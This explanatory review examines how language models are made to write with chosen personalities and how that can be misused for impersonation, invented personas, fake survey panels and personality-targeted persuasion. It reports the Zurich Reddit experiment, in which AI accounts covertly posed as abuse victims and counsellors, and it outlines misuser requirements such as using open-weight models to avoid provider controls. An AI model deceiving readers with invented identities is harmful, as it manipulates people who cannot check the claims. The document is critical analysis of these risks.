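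The method has trouble changing one trait at a time. In Blas and colleagues' tests, steering one trait also shifted the others, with an average absolute correlation of 0.4 in Qwen3-8B and 0.7 in Gemma 3 12B. Some overlap is realistic, since anxious people, for example, tend to be a little less agreeable. But no model reproduced all four of the human trait relationships the researchers looked for.

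Building a person out of separate traits is hard if changing one trait also changes others, and studies disagree on whether it does. Frising and Balcells found trait directions that were nearly independent, which would let a user add one each for Mara's quietness, worry and tidiness. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites work by Bhandari and colleagues that found that the Big Five directions depend on one another. If that is right, steering toward worry would also shift Mara's tidiness, and the user would have to correct for it.

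Steering can also distort the content while leaving the prose fluent. Blas and colleagues asked a Llama model for an essay on *Finding Nemo* and steered part of it toward sadism. The essay turned Nemo's anxious father into a villain who enjoys other characters' suffering. An impersonator who used this steering to get a colder tone would also get a false account of the film.

### Role and style change the trait

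People's personalities show more in some situations than in others. An extravert's insurance claim, for example, may not sound extraverted. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (Nagao, Terao and colleagues, 2026) tested how far this holds for a prompted model. GPT-5.2 produced 1,080 ten-turn dialogues in English and 1,080 in Japanese. In each, one speaker had either a high level of one Big Five trait or no assigned trait. That speaker played a casual chat partner, a salesperson in an electronics shop or a customer, and was told to be emotional, told to be rational, or given neither instruction. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then rated the speaker's personality from the dialogue.

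The researchers calculated roughly what share of the variation in these ratings came from each instruction. For openness, the role accounted for 42% and the instruction to be open for 25%, because even an "open" salesperson mostly talked about the purchase. For conscientiousness in casual chat, the emotional or rational style accounted for 64% and the trait instruction for under 7%. For agreeableness, style accounted for 45% and the trait instruction for about 10%. Neuroticism was the exception, with the trait instruction accounting for 93% in the comparison across roles.

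The shares depend on which roles and styles the researchers chose, and a dialogue between a nurse and a patient might give different ones. Asking for an emotional style, without specifying any trait, made the speaker seem more agreeable, less conscientious and less stable. Someone who wants a letter to seem orderly may therefore do better to ask for a rational tone than for a conscientious author. The results also give reason to doubt that a profile, once set, will show up equally in a diary, a complaint and a sales pitch.

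Nagao and colleagues had no human raters. A second AI judge agreed closely with the first on neuroticism (a correlation of 0.90) but much less on agreeableness (0.50). The researchers also did not measure how much real people's apparent personalities change between a chat and a shop, so it is unclear whether GPT-5.2's apparent personality changes more, less or about as much as a person's would.

PsychAdapter's output also depends on the kind of text it was trained on. In Vu and colleagues' samples, tweets generated for a disagreeable profile contain a lot of swearing, while blog posts generated for the same trait use fairly polite language. An imitator who set the right trait score but used a model trained on the wrong kind of text would still get the voice wrong.

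### Caricature and stereotype

All of these methods can exaggerate a trait, and exaggeration usually scores better on the tests because extremes are easier for a judge to label. In Nagao and colleagues' casual chats, every speaker the researchers had made neurotic received the highest possible neuroticism rating, even with instructions to be rational. But real worriers also have calm conversations, and Mara, at +1.7, could easily discuss a new kettle without mentioning her nerves.

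Li and colleagues found an odder exaggeration when they gave their models school-style tests. The larger Llama model scored about 60% in mathematics with no personality prompt, 62% when prompted to be low in neuroticism, and 29% when prompted to be high in it. Anxiety can affect people's performance, but a personality trait does not normally halve someone's mathematical ability. The model seems to have imitated a whole type of person, one who can't cope. Fine-tuning did not reliably fix this. The model scored 59% after being trained to imitate examples of high neuroticism, but 22% after being trained to prefer those examples to low-neuroticism replies, which is worse than with the prompt alone.

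A stereotype can also introduce unrequested traits. *The Personality Trap* (2026) compares the trait scores researchers gave to models with the questionnaire scores of the resulting personas. With ordinary inputs, GPT-4o's personas matched closely, averaging 3.06 for neuroticism against a target of 3.08 on a scale that runs to 6. When the researchers raised psychoticism, a scale for coldness and hostility, the older GPT-3.5 also raised its personas' extraversion from 2.52 to 3.71, while extraversion in GPT-4o's personas hardly changed. Better models may therefore be less prone to this error, at least on a questionnaire.

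Training on real people's posts makes a model rely less on its own clichés, but it also picks up the habits of the people who wrote them. About 43% of the bloggers in PsychAdapter's data were between 13 and 17, and none were over 47. When prompted for the hobbies of very extraverted people, the Llama version listed drinking, partying and drugs. That may describe some sociable teenagers of 2004, but it would poorly imitate a sociable retired teacher. Li and colleagues' Facebook users had a median age of 22, and they report biased output for some traits.

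Race is a more serious concern. One of PsychAdapter's published samples for very low agreeableness is "i swear people be talking crazy", which uses "be" for a habitual action, a feature of African American English. A few selected samples cannot establish a bias, but a word-based scoring program could easily count features of a dialect as signs of low agreeableness. A model trained on those scores would then use features of African American English when set to write as a disagreeable person.

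Caricature hinders a misuser more for some aims than for others. It is a serious defect in a forged message to Mara's sister, who knows how Mara writes. A stranger who skims a comment from an invented citizen might not notice the caricature, and might even find a familiar type easier to believe.

### What each method requires of a misuser

Prompting requires little more than a chatbot account and a description of the person. However, the company running the model can refuse a misuser's request, keep a record of it or close the account. A misuser can avoid these controls by using an *open-weight model*, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The same description then works on a private computer, where nobody else sees it.

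The other methods need access to the model's inner workings, which usually means using an open-weight model. Steering takes some programming but little data. Blas and colleagues used 1,000 short statements per trait, all written by another model. Their search for the right steering strength, however, took a lot of computing. Fine-tuning from scratch is the most demanding method because it needs a large collection of labelled examples and suitable hardware. But Li and colleagues have published their dialogues and code, so a second user could skip most of the work.

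Adapters reduce the effort further. Vu and colleagues offer trained adapters for the Big Five, depression and life satisfaction, along with the training data. These files are small compared with the model they modify, so they are easy to copy and share, and one base model can take a different adapter for each purpose. The download page says the tool is for research, not diagnosis. Once someone has the files, though, nobody can withdraw them or monitor their use, and users can ignore any request from the developers to label the output.

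The same adapter design works for any characteristic that a program can score in text, not only personality. Vu and colleagues warn that, with suitable data, this could include group identities such as race, and that subtle signs of belonging to a reader's own group could mislead or agitate that reader. Someone would first have to train such an adapter, but the published code shows how the parts fit together.

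The released files probably add little to what an impersonator could already do. Gemma-2B is a small model, and its samples are short, repetitive and sometimes absurd ("the best thing about summer is summer school"). A larger open-weight model given a good description of Mara would probably write a more convincing letter without an adapter. It could also use facts about her life, which five trait scores do not contain. PsychAdapter can work alongside a prompt that supplies such facts, but then much of what makes the letter sound like Mara would come from the prompt.

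The adapter's clearest advantage is that it can imitate many different writers. Chatbots tend to write in one mild, agreeable voice, which Stanford HAI calls "language from nobody", so a thousand comments from a single prompt may sound suspiciously alike. Because the adapter takes numbers as input, a program could give each invented author different scores, most of them near average, as in a real population. This would vary the tone without anyone writing a thousand descriptions, although each author would still need a name, a history and a reason to care about the subject.

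## Impersonation and invented identities

Someone who generates text with a chosen personality must also choose what name to sign it with. They may use a real person's name, as when a forger writes to Mara's sister as Mara. They may invent a person, such as a nurse who writes to the local paper about Sunday opening, or use many names, as when they send the council fifty letters, each signed with a different one. Each deception has to convince a different kind of reader, so success at one is weak evidence about the other two.

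### Copying a particular person

Criminals forged messages from other people long before language models existed. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) cites the British murder cases of Danielle Jones and Jenny Nicholl, in which the culprits sent text messages in the victim's name and copied her texting habits to mislead investigators. They were imitating the victim's writing style, so a personality profile would have added little.

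A forger with a language model could instead start from a profile. In *Stories of Your Life as Others*, Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic (2026) tested how much of a real person's profile survives in a long invented text. They used questionnaire answers from 290 people, covering six traits (five that resemble the Big Five, plus honesty-humility) and nine other scales, including trust and social anxiety. Claude Opus 4.6 turned each person's results into a description of about 1,000 words. GPT-4.1 then played that person in a 24-part interview about their life, which ran to roughly 8,000 words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then filled in the personality questionnaire using only the interview.

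The recovered trait scores correlated with the participants' own at 0.75 on average, from 0.68 for conscientiousness to 0.83 for extraversion. For comparison, when people retook a longer version of the questionnaire about two weeks later, the typical correlation was 0.89. Other combinations of models did almost as well. In another test, models matched a life story to one of five profiles with the biographical details removed. Two of the three models picked the correct profile about 79% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing.

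These results show that the scores clearly affected the stories, but not that the stories sounded like the participants. Programs usually recover personality much less accurately from people's real writing, so a story that reveals its supposed author's personality this clearly could well be a caricature.

The stories were also only weakly linked to how the participants talked. The researchers had models rate ten features, such as warmth and vulnerability, in the stories and in the same people's recorded conversations. Nine of the ten features correlated, but the average correlation was only 0.18. The conversations lasted three minutes, which would weaken any link. Nobody who knew the participants read the stories. The descriptions also included facts from the conversations and details of the person's appearance from webcam images, so the stories were not based on questionnaire scores alone.

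Wigler and colleagues note that employers, clinics and schools give many people personality questionnaires, and warn that someone with access to the results could generate text that mimics how a real person communicates. A forger who stole Mara's results would not have to infer her traits from her posts, which is unreliable, but the results would not include her nickname for her sister or the way she signs off.

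Models are still poor at picking up such habits from samples. Gupta and Ishihara chose 100 Amazon reviewers with unusually consistent styles. They gave six models three reviews by one person at a time and asked for a new review of a different kind of product. A program that compares writing styles then tested whether the new review could be by the same author. Gemini 3 Pro passed 32.5% of the time, Claude Opus 2.5% and Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5%. GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never passed. Detailed instructions about style made little difference for most models.

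Gemini owed much of its success to copying. With the simpler prompt, the researchers found 743 exact sentence matches between its reviews and the samples, compared with 58 between different reviews by the same people. Telling Gemini not to copy reduced the number of matches only to 690. Gupta and Ishihara reasonably don't count this as imitating a style, but a fraudster might not care. A sentence Mara once wrote will sound like Mara, and her sister is unlikely to check whether she has read it before. Copying helps less when the message has to say something new, such as why Mara suddenly needs money.

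How often an imitation passes also depends on the kind of writing. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, gave six older models five samples from each of 400 authors, plus a summary of what to write. A program accepted about 96% of the imitation emails as the author's own, but only 17% to 21% of the blog posts. It accepted about 85% of the emails even when the models had seen no samples. One person's work emails probably share so many subjects and conventions that a summary reveals much of what identifies the author. The samples raised acceptance by about ten percentage points for both emails and blogs, and giving the models more samples hardly helped.

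A determined forger could do better than these tests suggest, because both used simple prompts. Gupta and Ishihara cite an experiment by Alperin and colleagues in which more elaborate attacks fooled authorship-checking programs up to 78% of the time. They also cite studies in which human readers failed to notice imitations. Mara's sister may miss differences in style that a program would catch, but she can recognize that Mara would never ask for money by text.

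### The Zurich experiment

Strangers on a forum usually have nothing to compare a comment with. On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with nearly four million users, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies that change their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a University of Zurich team ran AI accounts there without telling the users or the moderators. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's draft summary of the experiment, does not name the researchers.

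The accounts posed as invented people with relevant and often painful experiences. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) lists a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* describes one account that claimed to belong to someone sexually abused at 15 by a 22-year-old woman, and another that claimed to belong to a domestic violence shelter worker.

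Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to label 1,532 of the comments, which the moderators had released. The accounts claimed a social, professional or personal identity in 43% of them, appealed to personal experience in 65%, and cited qualifications in only 4%. They posed as people who had seen the problem for themselves much more often than as experts. The researchers checked the identity labels on only 100 comments, so these percentages are approximate.

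For each post, the system chose one of three methods at random and wrote sixteen possible replies. Another model compared the replies in a knockout tournament, and the system posted the winner, usually within about 15 minutes. The researchers say they reviewed every comment for harmful content.

To personalise a reply, a model first guessed the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, but not their personality traits, from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the instructions for this step falsely stated that the users had consented.

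| Type of reply | What the model worked from | Replies that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| Personalised | The post and the user's guessed characteristics | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| Community style | The post, after training on earlier successful replies | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human comparison | Ordinary users' direct replies | 3% | 2% to 3% |

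Personalisation made almost no visible difference. If about a third of the 478 posts analysed fell into each group, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of seven percentage points to a gain of ten. Personalisation may have a modest effect, but the experiment provides no real evidence of one. A model trained on the forum's own successful replies did only about half as well as the two others, although it also differed from them in other ways.

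The comparison with humans is more striking but harder to interpret. Each AI reply was the best of sixteen, and the team chose only posts that a model could answer without recent knowledge. It also dropped more than half of the 1,061 posts it had replied to because they were later deleted. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, or less than 8%. This rate is lower presumably because it includes the deleted posts and follow-up comments. A delta also records what someone said in a public discussion, and nobody checked whether the change of mind lasted.

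### Why a claimed experience can persuade

An invented experience can persuade even when the writer's traits don't match the reader's. If a commenter claims to have seen people at a shelter harmed by angry arguments about men and women, someone who has never worked in one has a reason to defer, whether they are outgoing or shy. As with the invented nurse's letter, the reader can't check the claim. Disagreeing also becomes awkward, because it can mean telling an abuse victim that they are wrong about abuse. The supposed Black opponent of Black Lives Matter may gain credibility because readers who expect him to support the movement take his criticism as a sign of independence.

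To measure the effect of a claimed experience, researchers would need to show people the same argument with and without it. They could then separately vary whether the reply fitted the reader. The Zurich team did neither with the invented identities, which appeared wherever the models included them. The released comments aren't labelled by method, so nobody can work out the effect from them. Jaidka and Ahmed can count the claims but can't tell how many deltas those claims earned.

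A label at least gives readers a chance to discount an invented experience. The software developer Simon Willison recalls a Meta AI account telling a Facebook group that it had a child in a New York programme for gifted pupils. The claim was absurd, but the post was labelled as coming from Meta AI, a warning that readers on r/ChangeMyView did not have.

### The ethical response

The Zurich team told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. The moderators pointed out that the forum bans undisclosed AI content, complained to the university and asked it to stop publication. Retraction Watch reports that the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. But the university initially defended the project, replying that the insights were important, the risks were minimal and suppressing the results would be disproportionate.

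Before the study began, the university's ethics committee had called it exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice was not binding. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, announced formal legal demands. The researchers decided not to publish. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that they later apologised and permanently stopped using the data.

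The team's main defence was that people behave differently when they know someone is trying to persuade them. In *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, Ho (2025) reports their argument that experiments with consent cannot reproduce the situation of people facing real bad actors. Linch (2026) calls the study unethical in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, but thinks its unfairness makes it more informative about real misuse. Critics stressed the harm to the people involved and to the forum. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called it one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't arguing with bots.

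The defence is strongest for hiding the use of AI, since telling users would have changed what the experiment measured. It is much weaker for inventing a rape victim. The team could have compared generic and personalised replies while keeping claims of personal experience out of both. Instead, the study deceived people with invented experiences without measuring how much those experiences added to the replies' persuasiveness.

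### Whether readers notice

According to the Zurich summary, no forum user voiced a suspicion that the comments were AI-generated. Nobody had asked them to look, and some may have kept doubts to themselves. A newer study measured how well people can identify AI-generated text when they are looking for it. Sophie Körner, Sarah Osterholz and Boris Egloff collected 140 self-descriptions in German, half from 70 people and half from seven language models that each answered ten times. Ten human raters then judged whether a person or a model had written each text. They were right 83% of the time, while six chatbots averaged 67%, according to Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?*, published in November 2026. The two best chatbots did about as well as the average human rater.

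The human raters said they recognized the AI texts by their length and stilted, technical language. Both groups mistook AI texts for human ones more often than the reverse.

The 83% probably overstates how well people would spot an invented identity. The models were describing their own supposed personalities and were not told to pass as human, whereas an impersonator can ask for a short, informal message. Most of the models were old by late 2026, among them ChatGPT-3.5, Phi-3 and Orca 2. The raters also knew that some of the texts came from AI. Results from ten raters reading German texts may not carry over to other readers or languages.

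Even 83% accuracy would be a poor basis for accusing anyone on a forum. Suppose AI wrote 50 of 1,000 comments, and readers judged both AI and human comments correctly 83% of the time. They would flag about 42 AI comments, but also about 162 human ones. The raters in Mainz falsely accused people less often than this, but if AI comments were rare, many flagged comments would still be genuine. The problem is worse for someone like Mara, whose careful, formal prose could look stilted to a suspicious reader.

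### Keeping an invented person believable

A romance scam, in which a fraudster feigns affection to get money, can last for months, so the invented partner has to stay convincing for much longer than a forum comment does. In that time the partner may change jobs, fall ill or lose a parent, and has to react in character, as a real person would. Europol warned in 2023 that language models could help with fraud and phishing by imitating particular people or groups, as Gupta and Ishihara note. This warning was about what models could do, and does not establish that romance fraudsters use psychological profiles.

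*Do AI Personas Grow?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether simulated personalities change realistically after major events. Eleven models each played 100 invented people, who took a Big Five questionnaire, reflected on an event such as marriage, unemployment or retirement, and then retook the questionnaire. For 27 combinations of event and trait, research on real people suggests which way the trait should move. The typical result across models moved in the expected direction in 14 combinations and in the opposite direction in 13.

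Models simulated the effects of some events much better than others. As expected, most portrayed people as more conscientious after a promotion and more neurotic after a chronic illness. But they also portrayed people as more conscientious after retirement, when research finds that people tend to become less so. The size of the change was also usually wrong. Depending on the model, only 11% to 16% of responses moved in the expected direction by an amount within the human range.

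The characters also reacted too much alike. The typical standard deviation of their changes was 0.19 points on the five-point scale. The researchers compare this with a human range of 0.5 to 0.8, but that range appears to describe how much people's scores differ from one another, not how much their changes differ. A rough alternative takes a spread of 0.7 and a retest correlation of 0.8, close to the figures in Soto and John's study:

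$$0.7 \times \sqrt{2(1-0.8)} \approx 0.44$$

On that estimate, which includes ordinary measurement error, the models still produced less than half the human variation.

A victim of a romance scam might not notice any of this, because victims see messages and requests rather than questionnaire scores. In a separate check, changes in the characters' personalities also barely predicted changes in their decisions. The fraudster can edit the messages or leave out awkward events. A partner who becomes anxious after falling ill would suit the fraudster's purpose, and is the kind of character the models would portray well.

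### Filling a discussion or a survey

To invent a convincing crowd, it matters more that the characters vary than that each one is detailed. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) describes simulated Reddit discussions in which GPT-5.2 wrote 21,600 comments. In two of the three conditions, the model received a demographic profile and a writing-style profile built from Reddit data, plus the character's earlier comments. One condition also changed the mix of participants, choosing a female character 80% of the time in discussions of gaming and technology. The experiment aims to improve discussion, but someone could change the mix in the same way to misrepresent who belongs to a community.

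Smaller models may be enough for writing as an invented person. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) tests whether they can keep to eight personas, each with a political stance, a tone and habits of style, while replying to 180 old discussions from r/ChangeMyView. These were laboratory tests, and the personas were not defined by Big Five scores.

Simulated people can also answer surveys. For *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), researchers had a simulated panel rate 2,778 claims for trustworthiness, believability and signs of AI authorship. The panel rated the fact-checked claims as more believable on average than the AI-generated ones, but the researchers caution that this doesn't show it could tell individual claims apart. Such a panel is a legitimate research tool when everyone knows it is simulated, but submitting its answers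 as real people's is fraud, perhaps committed to collect a fee for each completed survey or to create the appearance of public support.

Fake respondents might be harder to detect in a single survey than in one that returns to the same people. In Wang, Wang and colleagues' tests, the characters' initial scores varied about as much as real people's, because the researchers had written different personalities for them, but their later changes were too similar. A survey company that re-interviewed its panel after a year might therefore see a suspicious pattern that it couldn't have seen the first time.

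Covert political campaigns have already used invented people. Jaidka and Ahmed cite a 2024 Reuters report that OpenAI had stopped five attempts to use its models for deceptive activity. They write that such operations generate comments and fake personas, but sometimes don't gain much of an audience. Their description does not mention psychological profiles.

Running the accounts may be harder than writing their comments. Ho reports that Reddit hid the posts of 21 of the Zurich team's 34 accounts within two weeks. The remaining 13 posted about 10 to 15 comments a day on a forum that received about 7,000 a day.

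## Experiments on messages matched to the reader's personality

The Zurich team did not try to match its replies to readers' personalities. The idea of such matching predates chatbots, and the best-known evidence for it comes from adverts made without a language model.

### Facebook adverts before language models

In 2017 Facebook advertisers could target people who liked a particular page, but could not target people by personality. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, used likes instead of a questionnaire. The MyPersonality data gave them the average trait scores of the people who liked each page. People who liked *Stargate*, for example, tended to be introverted, and those who liked "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverted. The researchers picked ten pages for each end of a trait and aimed adverts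 at the people who liked them.

Their first experiment advertised a British beauty retailer to women. The team tailored some adverts to extraverts and some to introverts, and showed both kinds to both audiences. The campaign reached about 3.1 million people and led to 390 purchases. People who saw an advert that matched their supposed personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy as people who saw a mismatched one. The rates were about 151 and 98 purchases per million people.

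The second experiment tested adverts for a crossword app, written for people either high or low in openness. Matched adverts led to 1.31 times as many installations per person reached as mismatched ones, but nearly all of the difference came from people low in openness. They installed the app 0.96% of the time after the matched advert and 0.41% after the mismatched one. People high in openness installed it slightly less often after the matched advert (0.48%, against 0.53%), though that difference could easily be chance. The advert for people low in openness therefore did at least as well as the other advert with both groups, perhaps because crosswords are a fairly conventional pastime.

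The first two experiments did not include a generic advert, but the third included a games company's standard text, which began "Ready? FIRE!" The company's existing audience was somewhat introverted, so the researchers wrote a gentler alternative: "Phew! Hard day? How about a puzzle to wind down with?" The gentle version led to 374 installations per 100,000 people and the standard one to 324. But this experiment had only one audience, and the gentle text might have worked better on extraverts too. Matz and colleagues report a further analysis suggesting that the gentle text's general appeal does not explain the whole gain.

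### Who saw which advert

Eckles and colleagues objected that the researchers had not controlled who saw each advert. An advertiser specifies an audience, but Facebook's software chooses who within it sees the advert, favouring people who seem likely to respond. Two adverts aimed at the same audience can therefore reach different people. If the introverted advert happened to go to women with more money to spend, it would sell more cosmetics regardless of its message.

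In *Reply to Eckles et al*, the researchers accept that such software can threaten the validity of field studies, but consider it highly unlikely to explain their results. The crossed design gives them some support. If the software had found better customers for only one of the adverts, that advert would have done better with both audiences, whereas matching means that each advert does better with the audience it was written for. The software could produce that pattern only by finding better customers for each advert within its intended audience. That could happen if early responses to an advert helped the software pick out the most receptive people in that audience. The wording would then still matter, but the software would exaggerate its effect.

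The beauty retailer's matched adverts attracted no more clicks than its mismatched ones, so the extra sales came from a higher rate of purchases per hundred clicks, 4.6 for matched adverts and 3.0 for mismatched ones. The matched wording may have attracted people who were readier to buy, or Facebook may have shown those adverts to such people in the first place, and the totals fit both explanations.

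Later research has strengthened the general objection. *The A-B Test Deception* distinguishes assigning people to an advert at random from showing it to them, two steps that advertisers tend to treat as one. A platform can assign people properly and still end up showing each advert to a different kind of viewer, a problem known as divergent delivery. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your ad Data?* (2025) describes a demonstration of this in a real campaign, but advises advertisers to keep running such tests if they only want to know which advert will do best on the same platform with the same settings. Someone running a covert campaign would be in the same position, because they would want the extra sales or votes and would not care whether the wording or the delivery software had produced them.

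### Adverts written by GPT-3 and ChatGPT

In 2024 Matz and a different group of colleagues published experiments in which a language model wrote the messages. They recruited people for online surveys, which avoided the delivery problem because the researchers decided what each person saw. But participants only said what they thought of an advert and did not buy anything.

For the first two studies, GPT-3 wrote pairs of iPhone adverts, one for people high on a trait and one for people low on it. Participants saw each pair together and marked an 11-point scale running from one advert to the other. This *bipolar* scale measures only which of the two a person prefers, so the result doesn't depend on whether they like iPhones or tend to give high ratings. Participants then took a Big Five questionnaire.

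| Trait | Study 1a (120 people) | Study 1b (471 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Extraversion | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Agreeableness | −0.17 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |

The figures are standardised, so in Study 1b, someone one standard deviation more extraverted than average had a preference for the extraverted advert that was 0.29 standard deviations stronger than average. Squaring the figures shows roughly how much each trait mattered. Extraversion accounted for about 8% of the differences in which advert people preferred, and openness for less than 3%. The larger study deserves more weight, and its effects were smaller for all three traits that had shown an effect. Telling some participants that AI had written or tailored the adverts made no significant difference.

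The team left out neuroticism because they expected calm, reassuring adverts to appeal to everyone. The studies therefore provide no evidence about neuroticism, Mara's most pronounced trait.

Results were less consistent for other products and profiles. In Study 2, with 192 people, adverts for Nike trainers showed a matching effect of 0.19 for both openness and extraversion, but none for conscientiousness or agreeableness. Messages about exercise, matched to whether people care more about achieving gains or preventing losses, had no significant effect. Speeches on climate change worked better when they appealed to a moral value the listener held, but only for three of the five values tested.

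A side-by-side comparison is also unlike ordinary life, in which Mara would see one advert and scroll on. Showing an introverted advert next to an extraverted one draws attention to the difference the researchers are studying. In Study 3a, they therefore showed people the iPhone adverts one at a time and asked how much they would pay for the phone, up to $1,000. For each extra standard deviation of extraversion, people offered $33 more after seeing the extraverted advert. In a similar study of climate speeches, a politician whose message suited the listener's politics gained about $2 in hypothetical donations out of a possible $100.

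Study 3c was even stricter, because each of its 320 participants saw only one version of the iPhone advert and one climate speech. Matched messages still got better ratings, with effects of 0.25 and 0.23. The effects on what people said they would pay or donate fell to 0.04 and 0.08, and neither was statistically significant.

### What a comparison with a generic message adds

All of these studies compared matched messages with mismatched ones. That comparison can mislead, as in this invented example. A library sends each of a group of quiet, anxious readers like Mara one of three notices and asks them to rate how persuasive it is from 1 to 7. The matched notice mentions the returns box by the side door. The generic notice says "Please return your books on time." The mismatched notice, written for outgoing people, invites readers to bring their books back on Friday night and stay for a drink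 with the staff.

| Notice | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Matched | 5.2 |
| Generic | 5.1 |
| Mismatched | 4.3 |

The gap between matched and mismatched has two parts:

$$\underbrace{5.2 - 4.3}_{0.9} = \underbrace{5.2 - 5.1}_{0.1} + \underbrace{5.1 - 4.3}_{0.8}$$

Of the 0.9 gap between the matched and mismatched notices, 0.8 comes from the party invitation putting anxious people off. A library that switched from the generic notice to the matched one would gain only 0.1. Researchers who didn't test the generic notice could mistake the 0.9 gap for strong evidence that tailoring works.

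The split also determines how accurate a sender's profiles need to be. With these figures, a correct profile gains 0.1 over the generic notice and a completely wrong one loses 0.8, so tailoring works better only if the sender is right about more than eight in nine readers. Most real mistakes would be less drastic than sending Mara a party invitation, so the required accuracy would be lower, but a sender who has to guess traits from posts will often guess wrong.

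Researchers still need the mismatched notice to check that any gain comes from matching, so a good experiment includes all three.

The last of the 2024 studies compared personalised adverts with generic ones, but didn't test mismatched ones. The team invited back 297 people whose trait scores they already had, and ChatGPT wrote each person an advert for whichever of three traits was most extreme in their profile. For a weekend in Rome, people who first saw a personalised advert rated it 0.43 points higher on a 7-point scale than people who first saw a generic one, and said they would pay $117 more. When the team compared each person's responses to both adverts, the differences were smaller, at 0.24 points and $58. The personalised adverts for trainers had no significant advantage.

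These gains are measured against a generic message, which is the comparison that matters to an advertiser, but they may not come from matching. An advert that promises a disorganised person a spontaneous weekend in Rome could also appeal to organised people, and is probably livelier than one written for no particular reader. The team acknowledge that they cannot say in general how much matched messages help or how much mismatched ones hurt.

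The researchers had also hoped to use each person's whole profile, but ChatGPT wrote one sentence for openness, another for extraversion and a third for conscientiousness, instead of writing for somebody with all three traits. An advert for Mara would have contained a line for a quiet person followed by a line for a tidy one. Newer models would probably do better, but the published effects are for messages matched to one trait at a time.

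### Political messages

Political persuasion is where people most fear personality targeting, largely because of Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that claimed to have swayed voters in 2016 by exploiting their psychological profiles. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, tested the idea on British adults with a single trait, openness. A program scored real political adverts from Facebook by how much their wording should appeal to open people. Each participant rated ten adverts for persuasiveness from 1 to 5 and took a questionnaire. The researchers then calculated how badly each advert fitted each reader:

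$$\text{mismatch} = |z_{\text{reader}} - z_{\text{advert}}|$$

Here each $z$ is an openness score in standard deviations from the average. In two studies of ordinary political adverts that the researchers had selected, with 440 and about 800 people, each extra unit of mismatch lowered the rating by 0.07 and 0.08. The researchers then had language models rewrite adverts for people high or low in openness, and the matching effect was weaker. It was 0.03 with ChatGPT's versions and 0.01 with GPT-3's, though the GPT-3 result narrowly missed statistical significance.

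Simchon and colleagues compared adverts that fit the reader's personality better with adverts that fit it worse. They had no generic condition, although they describe the personalised adverts as more effective than non-personalised ones. The follow-up study *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* also compares matched adverts with mismatched ones. The effects are in the same direction as those in older research. Simchon and colleagues cite a review of 702 experimental tests, which found an average correlation of 0.17 between matching messages to people's characteristics and persuasion.

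A much larger experiment had all three kinds of message. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, recruited 8,587 Americans and had GPT-4 write arguments of about 200 words on the spot, each about one of four political issues. Some people got a generic argument. Others got one tailored to between one and nine details about themselves, or to incorrect details. A control group read nothing. Everyone then answered five questions about the issue, so the experiment measured people's attitudes rather than their opinion of the message.

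| Issue | Matched | Generic | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| All four combined | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

The figures are percentage points of extra support compared with the control group. Overall, the generic arguments did slightly better than the tailored ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. The reported p-value (0.226) implies a 95% interval from about 3.6 points worse for tailoring to 0.8 points better, so this kind of tailoring could have a small benefit but not a large one. Giving GPT-4 more facts about a person made no clear difference either.

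The NATO result resembles the library example, but it comes from real people, and here the generic argument beat both the matched and mismatched ones. Matched arguments clearly beat mismatched ones, by 4.66 points, so if Hackenburg and Margetts had compared only those two, they could have reported that microtargeting works on the issue of NATO.

They suggest several reasons. The best argument for a policy may depend little on who reads it. GPT-4 may have been wrong about what particular groups believe, or may have written for the most typical member of a varied group in a way that other members found stereotyped. The tailoring was also weak. People who read a matched argument were only about four percentage points more likely than other participants to say that it would appeal most to someone somewhat like themselves.

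GPT-4 received data on age, ethnicity, gender, education, religion, occupation, location, party, ideology and political engagement, but no personality scores. In a letter to the journal, Teeny and Matz argued that a null result was to be expected from such simple data and that GPT-4 had not personalised the messages enough. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) called the first point puzzling, since decades of political research show that party, race and age strongly affect people's views. They added that campaigns have this information but rarely have psychological profiles. They agreed that the tailoring was slight, but denied having concluded that personalisation cannot work.

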